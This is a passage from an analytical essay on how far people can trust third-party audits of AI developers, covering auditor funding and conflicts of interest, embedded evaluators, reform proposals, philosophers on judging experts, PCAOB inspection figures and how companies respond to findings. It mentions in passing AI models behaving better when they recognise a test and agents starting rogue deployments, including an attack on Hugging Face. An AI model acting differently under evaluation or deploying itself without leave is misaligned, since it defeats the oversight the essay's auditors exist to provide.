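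Auditors in Gujarat made appointments, so a factory could turn on its pollution controls for the day, much as an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. The colleges avoided this problem by making surprise visits. Surprise inspections of an AI company's records might also avoid it when auditors check claims about the company's conduct.

Despite these differences, the main result is a warning for AI. Gujarat's auditors were certified, measured physical quantities against legal limits, and could lose their licences for lying, yet they misreported on a large scale when the factories hired them. AI auditors work to vaguer standards and their errors are harder to prove, so the same arrangement would be unlikely to work better for them.

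### METR's money and friends

METR has avoided the most obvious form of this conflict by accepting no funding from AI companies and refusing donations made or directed by people who work for the leading developers. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding scheme run by the conference organisation TED, as well as several foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It also receives a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office.

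METR does accept free use of the companies' models. Gyges objects that this usage is the main product AI companies sell and that METR's share is worth millions of dollars. The objection is partly right, because METR uses some of the free tokens for its general research and engineering, and losing that subsidy would hurt. But when METR uses OpenAI's models to investigate OpenAI, the free usage is like an accountant's free access to a client's books, which nobody would call a bribe. METR could deal with most of the problem by paying the list price for general work, or by publishing what each company gives it every year.

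Gyges also traces the donations further back. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety work, and its main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre from which METR split off. Gyges writes that METR has mostly cut that tie but recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof.

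In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds similar connections across the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The head of Guidelight, one of the members, used to advise OpenAI and then ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. A METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the inspectors were funded by a charity whose money came from oil.

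The comparison is a fair challenge, but a charity with oil wealth would presumably want oil to look clean, whereas many of the donors behind AI auditors gave money because they fear AI could be catastrophic. They may welcome alarming findings even if they own shares in a developer. A donor who fears AI and owns shares in Anthropic would probably most like to hear that AI is very dangerous and that Anthropic is handling it well. METR's November conclusions only partly match that, because METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but criticised the company's public figure for research speed.

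Shared donors and board members also make agreement between auditors weaker evidence. If METR and Transluce both approved a claim, a reader couldn't treat the two approvals as independent.

An auditor's social ties to AI developers are harder to trace than its financial ties. METR has disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic if accountants' rules applied to it, because an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

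METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a good test for such cases. Staff list the potential conflicts of everyone who worked on an assessment, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman thinks the whole field might well fail this test if the public applied it. One weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction. METR promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove, so readers can sometimes apply the test themselves, but only to conflicts METR has recognised.

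### Auditors that charge

Other auditors think they should be paid. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

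An adequate fee lets an auditor do the work properly. Gujarat's auditors often charged too little to do the work at all, and an auditor funded by donations may have to do less thorough work when donors lose interest. Apollo's fixed-fee rules remove any bonus for a favourable report, but they don't remove V in the formula above, the value of keeping the client, so Apollo still has a reason to want the next contract.

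Accenture, one of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, is such a large consulting firm that losing Anthropic's evaluation work would hardly affect it. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A damning report on Claude would therefore harm a service that Accenture sells. This looks like the kind of "other significant commercial business" that the AI Evaluator Forum wants to rule out.

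Financial auditors have faced a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other services than for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Accenture's criticisms of Claude deserve more weight than its praise, although its engineers may well be excellent and it may have separated its evaluators from its sales staff.

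### FrontierMath

Funding can also affect an evaluator's freedom to publish, as it did at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25 per cent of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent.

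OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch disclosed this in a revised version of its paper at about the time of the announcement, but the news spread only in January 2025. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that the group should have been more open and said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3. OpenAI also had many of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was keeping back a set OpenAI had not seen.

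Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement. But an outside test is valuable because readers don't have to take the developer's word, and for a month many of them were relying on a verbal promise they didn't know about. If they had known, they could have waited for Epoch's own results. The released o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That doesn't prove the earlier figure false, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing time and an earlier set of problems.

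Epoch's mistake was less in taking OpenAI's money than in signing a contract that gave OpenAI a say in when readers would learn about the funding. An auditor should never give up the right to name its funders, even if it has to keep the amount secret.

### Auditors with a desk in the building

An auditor embedded in a company can lose some of its independence even if the company pays it nothing. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk start going to staff drinks on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

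Gyges adds that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Gyges believes few of the 35 work directly on evaluations. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026) also questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

Gyges calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie, but there is no good evidence that it was one. METR lacks a supervisor's legal powers, but Amodei may only have meant that outsiders can work inside a company without stopping its work, and he is right about that.

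*Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces an earlier statement in which METR explained that its work on GPT-4 and an early Claude had consisted of informal pilots and that nobody should consider those models "audited". METR did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. Its access and ambitions have grown a great deal since then, but Amodei, not METR, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

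The banking precedent is also less reassuring than it sounds. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His report described staff who were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. If supervisors with legal powers and government salaries could defer too much to the banks, authority and independent pay do not fully protect auditors from the wish to get along with the people they work beside.

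But keeping auditors out of the building also limits what they can learn. METR had to read the private version of Anthropic's risk report to find out that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Chiodo himself says that auditors can be overwhelmed by documents and that they need access to people above all. With that access, they would probably get to know some of those people and perhaps like them.

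A better reply to the critics is that embedded auditors can publish unfavourable findings. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, though Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. In November, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A thoroughly captured auditor would have been less open about this. But friendships and habits of deference could take years to develop, so the disclosure is much better evidence about METR's early work inside Anthropic than about what it will do later.

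Critics and defenders of embedding could both get some of what they want if one team gathered the evidence and another judged it. The embedded team would read the files and talk to staff, and colleagues who had never visited the company would write the conclusions. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that gives this idea some support. It found that one credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side.

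METR's own study of research speed suggests that two or three people can investigate a single question well. But Gyges is right that METR, at its present size, could not monitor a company of thousands, so its presence at Anthropic does not show that somebody is checking everything.

### Changing who chooses and pays

Several reforms could make auditors less dependent on the companies they check. The table compares each reform's likely effect on each part of independence.

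| Remedy | Money | Selection | Social ties | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Large improvement | None, unless the fund also picks the auditor | None | Small improvement, since the auditor has less to lose |
| Assigned auditors | Some improvement if the fee is fixed | Large improvement | Some improvement | None |
| Rotation | Little | None if the developer picks the successor | Large improvement | None |
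| Industry standards body | Depends on who can withhold money | Large improvement if it assigns auditors | Some improvement | Depends on its rules |

Pooled funding is probably the easiest reform. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay auditors regardless of what they found. Even the more thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend for leading developers start at about $1 million, a trivial sum for these companies. METR already has some of this independence because it has a mix of donors, so no single developer can cut off its income. Access is harder to secure, because a fund cannot buy it from an unwilling developer.

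If auditors were assigned to developers, and a law required developers to accept them, lenient auditors would lose their advantage in winning work. The shortage of auditors is a serious obstacle, especially in fields such as biological weapons, where only a handful of organisations may be competent. A developer might also have good reasons to object to a particular auditor, such as poor security. It could be allowed to reject one candidate, provided that it had to make the rejection public.

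Rotating auditors has a long history in accountancy, and three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once testified in favour of making it compulsory, without success. Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, but auditors still misreported. A firm that had to leave one factory would want work at another, so a reputation for leniency was just as valuable.

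For AI auditors, rotation makes more sense as a way to keep them from growing too friendly with a developer's staff than as a way to reduce their financial dependence on the developer. An auditing organisation could keep its contract but replace the individuals working on site every year or two. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one power station, and Bak-Coleman sees those inspectors as the model for embedded evaluators. New people would need weeks to learn a developer's systems, which is a real drawback when models change every few months. Banning auditors from taking a job at the developer for a year or two after an audit would be less disruptive and would remove another reason to be lenient.

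The most ambitious proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require embedded evaluators.

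Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which charges them fees, sends its own examiners and can expel them. The SEC, a government agency, oversees FINRA. A similar body for AI could adopt most of what worked in Gujarat by collecting the money for audits, assigning the auditors and sending a second team to re-check a sample of their findings.

But FINRA has thousands of members, so no single broker can threaten its budget. A body for the most advanced AI might depend on four or five companies, including Hassabis's employer, for nearly all its income, and any one of them could do it great damage by leaving. If the same companies also appointed its board and wrote its tests, the developers would still be collectively choosing their auditors. To be more independent than today's arrangements, the body would need compulsory membership, a levy members could not withhold,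 and a board they did not control.

Elon Musk has suggested a cheaper alternative, in which rival developers test each other's models before release. A rival's approval would be unusually convincing because it has no wish to flatter, but its criticisms would be less convincing because it would gain from a competitor's delay. With so few companies involved, they might also learn to go easy on each other, since a company that fails a competitor's model could soon have its own model tested by that competitor.

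## How a non-expert can judge an auditor

Whoever chooses AI auditors, users will still have to decide whether to believe them. Someone who can't tell whether Claude is safe can't easily tell whether METR tested it properly either. Socrates raises this problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

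The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree. He thought Hardwig had been too quick to call a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Novices can't use their own opinions on the subject, but Goldman listed five other kinds of evidence they might have:

- the arguments the experts give;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
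- what third parties think of them, including any qualifications they hold;
- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

A lay reader can usually follow parts of an audit report, even if much of it is too difficult. For example, anyone can understand METR's complaint that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Readers can also watch how experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, Goldman takes that as some evidence that the first knows the subject better. He warns against judging by fluency, since a well-coached speaker can sound better informed than they are.

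A second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if that expert was more likely to agree when the claim was true than when it was false. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. News outlets were in much the same position when they repeated Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, because they had no way to check it.

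As an example of how interests might bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may back the more promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap, but a reader who knew only who paid for each study would still have good reason to treat the two groups differently. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to spot. If most people who become AI auditors already fear advanced AI, comparing one auditor with another won't reveal how that fear affects their judgement.

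Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all. He answered the objection that a novice can't tell which of an expert's past answers were right by pointing out that some questions get easier with time. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on the day will know.

METR's pilot report on early 2026 shows how hard this can be. The attack on Hugging Face fits the report's conclusion that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. The report's reassurance about large ones is harder to judge. OpenAI took more than a week to notice suspicious activity, which seems to count against the reassurance, but METR was describing only what an active investigation would find over the next few months. METR earns less credit for a correct forecast when so many conditions make it hard to get wrong.

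### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she set out criteria for judging scientists and argued that applying them to global warming was "easy for anyone of ordinary education with access to the Web".

Anderson wants laypeople to ask how expert someone is, on a scale that runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to leaders of the relevant field. They should also look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, plagiarism or a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Finally, they should check whether the expert answers to other experts by sharing data and responding to objections, and whether the trustworthy experts agree.

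Her tests of honesty and openness work fairly well for AI auditors. A user can look up whether an auditor publishes its methods and replies to critics. METR would get a mixed mark for its Hugging Face investigation, because it described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. The scale of expertise works badly because it measures standing in research, and a celebrated computer scientist may not know how to discover that a company has left out a folder.

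The main obstacle is the lack of expert consensus. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts agree. Many climate scientists have studied global warming, but a private claim by an AI company may get only one auditor, and METR's own team disagreed about how much Anthropic's research had sped up. By Anderson's rule, users should have no opinion on most audited claims. That is too strict for someone who must decide this week whether to put clients' files into a chatbot, but Anderson's caution is partly justified because one audit is more like a single study than a settled finding.

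*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about Goldman's whole approach. It accepts that judging the experts is more promising than judging the issue oneself, but doubts that this can reliably take a novice from doubt to a better justified judgement. That may be true when two experts have similar training and funding, but it seems too pessimistic when the user only has to notice that an auditor never saw the records.

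In practice, a user with an hour to spare could check some of this evidence and would need specialists for the rest:

| Evidence | What a user could check in an hour | What needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether the audit's conclusion matches the claim in the advert | Whether the tests could have detected the problem |
| Agreement | Whether a second auditor gathered its own evidence | Whether both used methods with the same weakness |
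| Qualifications | Who the auditors are and what they did before | Whether that work was any good |
| Interests | Funders, fees and other contracts, if disclosed | Undisclosed ties, or a bias across the field |
| Track record | Whether the auditor has published unfavourable reports | Whether its earlier findings were right |
| Openness | Whether it publishes its methods and answers critics | Whether the data support the conclusion |

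An hour's reading therefore says more about an auditor's honesty than about its competence.

### Who audits the auditors?

For everything in the last column, the user needs another expert, and somebody has to vouch for that expert too. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, the sociologist Shapiro (1987) studied how people come to rely on strangers such as brokers and pension managers, and on the auditors, inspectors and insurers who watch them. Like the people they watch, these watchers know more than the public, need room to use their judgement, and work out of sight. Society therefore appoints others to watch them, but the same difficulties arise with each new layer, and Shapiro argued that the extra oversight is sometimes wasted.

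An extra guardian can even make things worse. Shapiro describes swindlers who told investors that an insurance company protected their money. The insurer was a shell company, often run by the swindlers themselves, with a logo much like that of the federal agency that insures bank deposits. The offer of insurance persuaded many wary investors to invest.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing had spread from company accounts to British hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors who can't assess the work itself tend to check the organisation's system for checking it, and that organisations learn to produce whatever paperwork the auditors need. The audit can then become a ritual that reassures people however good or bad the work is. This criticism applies more to the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers a company's management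 routines, than to METR's Hugging Face investigation, in which the researchers read what the agents had done and contradicted OpenAI.

Onora O'Neill worried that such checks could make people less trustworthy. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she gives the example of schools that choose easier exams to improve their results, and suggests that people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". Similarly, an AI company that regulators judged by its number of reported incidents would have a reason to define "incident" narrowly, and engineers who know that auditors will read their messages may have their frank conversations elsewhere. Either response would give the public more reason to be suspicious.

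O'Neill pointed out that reports of mistrust had grown while audits multiplied. This is weak evidence that audits cause mistrust, since mistrust may equally have caused the audits, and she doubted that polls show whom people really trust. Her proposal for "intelligent accountability" has held up better. Professionals would explain their work to independent people with the time and experience to judge it. Embedded auditors come much closer to this than a seal on a website does.

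### Where the regress can stop

O'Neill thought the question of who guards the guardians had no complete answer, but a partial one may be enough. The earlier doubter gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, and gives the auditor a 20 per cent chance of approving anything. A favourable report should raise this doubter's belief in the claim to 0.49. If an overseer catches half of the automatic approvals and makes the auditor do the work properly, belief rises to 0.61. If the overseer also gives way one time in five, belief still reaches 0.58. Somebody who watched the overseer could add at most another 0.03, so further layers of oversight soon stop mattering much.

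Oversight of an auditor helps only if the auditor and the overseer fail for different reasons. An overseer that gives in to the same developers on the same occasions as the auditor gives a non-expert no further reason to trust the audit.

The chain can also end in evidence that anyone may inspect. Most users will never look at it, but they can benefit if a competent critic does. O'Neill adds that large amounts of information help little unless people can trace the information to a source and check it. With AI audits, the more common problem is too little information, because developers can remove so much of the evidence.

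Rivals and critics have a motive to look for mistakes, and they can do so without being appointed, as the researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki did. But outsiders can examine only what they have access to, and the companies' rules may restrict even that. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review which found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Leading companies' terms of service banned much of the testing that might reveal flaws. Klyman, Longpre and the other reviewers proposed a "safe harbor" for people who test models in good faith. Where researchers risk a ban or a lawsuit, a lack of public criticism is poor evidence that an audit was sound.

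A good track record could also stop the regress, since the user would no longer need anyone to vouch for the auditor. Few AI auditors have been working long enough to have one, and the models they test keep changing. The remaining possibility is an overseer with legal powers.

### The overseer of American company auditors

American accountants already have such an overseer. After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It visits the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and the law requires it to publish a report on each inspection.

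The inspectors re-examine parts of selected audits. Their best-known measure is the share of those audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The latest results came out in August 2026, and Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, compared them with earlier years:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
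| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB put the rate for all the firms it inspected at 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors therefore often found that professional auditors had done too little, even though those auditors worked to detailed standards and faced legal penalties. AI auditors have no comparable inspectors, and some of their conclusions probably lack enough evidence too.

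The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the figures don't mean that a third of BDO's clients published false accounts. At Deloitte, inspectors picked 48 of the 64 audits for risk and 12 at random. All three deficient audits were among those picked for risk, as all nine had been the year before. The 24 audits picked at random over the two years therefore had no deficiencies, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, up to about 12 per cent of Deloitte's audits in general could still be deficient.

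A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong. In one case, Deloitte tested no controls over the prices a company used to record revenue in certain business units, and checked too small a sample in another part of its work. The inspectors did not classify any of the three opinions as incorrect. They work from the auditor's files and have no direct access to the company's books, so they can often say only that the auditor didn't know enough. An overseer of AI auditors would probably face the same limit. It could learn whether METR had good grounds for a conclusion about Anthropic, but not necessarily whether the conclusion was true.

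By law, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for a year, and publishes them only if the firm hasn't addressed them by then. On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB released withheld parts of two older reports for this reason. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to improve, but investors don't learn about the problem in the meantime.

The sharp fall in 2025 raises the regress again, because the question is now whether the PCAOB itself can be trusted. George Kramer, who worked there as a lawyer for twelve years, doubts in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that better auditing explains the whole fall. Based on past trends, he would have expected a rate of 14 to 17 per cent for the Big Four, rather than 8.

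Under the Trump administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can ask the board to change a draft report and can then appeal to the SEC, and the law keeps both steps secret. Among the Big Four, EY's rate fell the most, and both the PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant used to work at EY. Kramer has no direct evidence that anyone intervened and admits he is speculating. EY attributes the drop to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

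Other figures are mixed. Audit regulators around the world found problems in 35 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2025, slightly more than the year before, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. So the improvement wasn't worldwide, even though the survey covered the same six international networks. But the PCAOB has not stopped looking for faults. It found them in a third of the audits it inspected at BDO and Grant Thornton. It also found them in 66 per cent of the brokerage-firm audits it inspected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). If the PCAOB has become more lenient, it has done so mainly with the largest firms, as Kramer suspects.

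The PCAOB's legal powers did not remove the need for someone to check the PCAOB itself, but open evidence made that easier. Kramer could question its results because it has to publish them, but he couldn't settle the matter because it doesn't publish the findings it dropped. An overseer of AI auditors should publish both its results and the findings it drops, with a reason for dropping each one.

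### Standards for AI auditors

Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* sets out how AI auditing could become a profession with its own overseers. It recommends that governments prioritize a skills framework and professional standards. Professional bodies would reassess their members' competence, keep a public register, take complaints from whistleblowers and publish the results of disciplinary cases. Auditors would have to carry professional indemnity insurance once insurers offer suitable policies.

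A register and a disciplinary record would let users check in minutes what now takes a specialist to check. A more important suggestion is that members' contracts might let the professional body see information about their clients, because the body could not properly inspect an audit without it. Developers may resist giving that access.

Shapiro's work suggests a further difficulty, since critics warned her field long ago that self-regulation tends to catch weak and marginal practitioners and overlook faults that are standard practice. In a field as small as AI auditing, nearly everyone on a disciplinary panel would know the accused.

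Governments have begun to write shared guidance for third-party evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Canada, one of those countries, has also published advice on disclosure. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating the purpose of a test and the kind of use it represents, such as use by an ordinary person or an attacker. UK AISI describes the Canadian position as a case for maximum transparency, with exceptions for details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil a test.

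Readers can judge an auditor against that and ask for an explanation when it withholds more. But best practice documents are only advice, and an auditor can say it follows one without any inspector checking.

### Reading an audit summary

In this invented example, a physiotherapist uses a chatbot to tidy up her notes on patients. The developer has promised never to train its models on users' conversations. It recently had to correct its account of a security incident, so she gives the promise only a 20 per cent chance of being true. Then the developer announces that an outside audit found no evidence of training on conversations "without permission". She spends an hour on six questions.

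1. What did the developer claim? The words "without permission" weren't in the original promise. She opens her settings and finds a permission switch that was on by default. The audit is therefore about people who have turned it off. She turns it off and reads on to learn whether the switch works.
2. Who checked? The announcement names a data security firm. She finds the same report on the firm's own website, so the developer probably hasn't invented it. The two lead auditors have published work on searching large datasets, though she can't tell how good it is.
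3. What access did they have? The auditors opened 500 accounts with the switch off, typed a different made-up phrase into each, waited eight weeks and searched the training data for the phrases. That would probably expose a broken switch. But the developer supplied the list of datasets, and a dishonest developer could have left some out. The search would also miss conversations that software had reworded before training, and she would need a specialist to say how likely that is.
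4. Who paid? The developer paid a fixed fee and buys nothing else from the firm. The firm would presumably still like to be hired again.
5. What did they withhold? The developer removed the names of the datasets. The auditors state that this doesn't affect their conclusion, but they don't give the number of datasets, so outsiders can't notice if the list looks short.
6. Has this auditor published bad news before? Its website has eleven earlier reports, and two of them went against the company that had paid. She finds this reassuring, although clients may have kept other reports private.

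She guesses that there is a one in ten chance the firm would approve anything, and that otherwise its search would lead it to approve 90 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Her belief that the switch works should then rise from 0.20 to 0.38. If the auditors had looked for the datasets themselves, and that had cut the 30 per cent to 5, her belief should have risen to 0.61. She needed no technical training to see that the developer had supplied the list of datasets. She leaves the switch off, keeps her patients' names out of the chatbot, and writes to the developer to ask why the auditors couldn't look for the datasets themselves.

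## What happens after an unfavourable finding

The developer may never answer the physiotherapist's letter, and would lose little by ignoring it. Developers can ignore auditors too. Whether a developer corrects a fault depends partly on what it stands to lose when someone finds one. That potential loss also affects how much the developer's claims are worth as evidence before anyone has checked them.

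### Penalties as evidence

A developer has a good reason not to make a false claim if it expects to be found out and to suffer serious consequences. When such a developer makes a claim, that is some evidence that the claim is true. As with a favourable audit, the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is.

The doubter gives a developer's deletion promise a 20 per cent chance of being true. In this example, a developer that really deletes conversations would always advertise this, while one that secretly keeps them would make the same claim 80 per cent of the time because it has little to fear. The honest developer is then 1.25 times as likely to advertise deletion as the dishonest one, so the advert should raise the doubter's belief only to 24 per cent. If heavy penalties cut the dishonest developer's rate to 10 per cent, the ratio would be 10 and belief should rise to 71 per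 cent. Even before any inspection, that is not far below the 82 per cent that a sound audit would justify.

The calculation is the same as for a lenient auditor. Lying is profitable if the gain from being believed is greater than the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss in fines, customers and reputation. Suppose a false safety claim brings in $20 million of sales. A fine of $1 million would not deter the developer even if exposure were certain. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3 per cent of revenue is $600 million, and even a one in twenty chance of paying it costs $30 million on average.

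Audits make a developer's claims more believable by raising the chance that false ones will be exposed. If the developer can't predict which claims an auditor will check, all of them become more believable.

The argument fails when a false claim is unlikely to be discovered. A company that keeps a second copy of users' conversations on a hidden system has little to fear from even an enormous fine. The argument also fails when the developer has little left to lose (for example, because it is close to bankruptcy), or when admitting the truth would hurt it as much as being caught.

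Penalties for lying don't prevent honest mistakes. Anthropic presumably believed its first count of three incidents, so the threat of a fine for deception would not have changed it. A penalty for carelessness might have led the company to look for missing transcripts before it published.

Harsh penalties can also make developers less open. A developer that fears a fine for any specific statement that turns out to be false may make only claims too vague to check. If it is fined for every incident it admits, it has less reason to search its own records. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by fining companies much less when they report themselves promptly.

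Liability may also affect a company's wording. Anthropic was franker about the speed of its research with prospective investors in the autumn than it had been with the public in August. American law makes companies liable for misleading people they sell shares to, which may explain the difference. But Anthropic's models had also improved in the meantime, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How companies respond to outside findings

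An unfavourable report would be somewhat reassuring if exposing a problem usually led to its correction. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to find out how often it does. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about advanced models.

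The researchers classed a minority of these findings, 211, as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The researchers then searched for a public response from the company that was specific, proportionate to the risk and explicitly linked to the finding. A change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access would count.

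The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. They could document an effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Companies did not necessarily ignore 86 per cent of the serious problems. A company may fix a fault without mentioning who found it, perhaps to avoid embarrassment or to keep attackers from learning about it. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have dealt with 57 per cent of the total. Some findings may have concerned models that the developer was about to replace, and a company may reasonably think that a tester got something wrong. Whether a response was "proportionate" is a matter of judgement. Casper has also argued elsewhere for giving outside evaluators more access.

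The sample also leaves out findings that never became public. Charnock and colleagues point out that a clause letting a developer withdraw from a review can leave readers with only a statement that the review took place. Developers might act on private findings more often than on published ones, since a developer that invites testers in before a release can still change the model. They might also do so less often, if they mainly suppress the findings they don't intend to act on.

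However, the study measured what matters to users. A user who reads that a model has a dangerous flaw needs to know whether the company has fixed it, and can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix. In about six out of seven cases, the user would have found no clear answer.

Some findings lead to changes. Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring. Anthropic announced that it had largely fixed the fault Apollo found in an early version of Claude Opus 4. But such an announcement is itself a claim by the developer, and the Belfer study counted announcements without establishing whether the fixes worked.

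*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a way to close this gap. The company would document what it had done and why, and send the record to its auditor and to the body that oversees auditors. The auditor would then retest the product in the settings where people use it and check that the repair had not caused related faults. The company and the overseer would get the full record, while other parties would get only the findings relevant to them or anonymous summaries. This would protect secrets, but the public might still not learn whether a particular developer had passed its retest.

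Casper and his co-authors compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs similar formal procedures for responding to a finding and following it up. Few of the rules in force in December 2026 contain such procedures.

### What the law requires

| Rule and status | Who needs an outside audit | Who does it | What the public sees | Largest penalty |
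|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Nobody | Not applicable | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Nobody | Not applicable | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026 | Signatories of the code, for most models that pose "systemic risk" | Independent evaluators chosen by the developer; the Commission can also test models or appoint experts | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage risk | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
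| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress | Large developers every year; the very largest continuously | An auditor with no financial ties; for the very largest, one with a government licence | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

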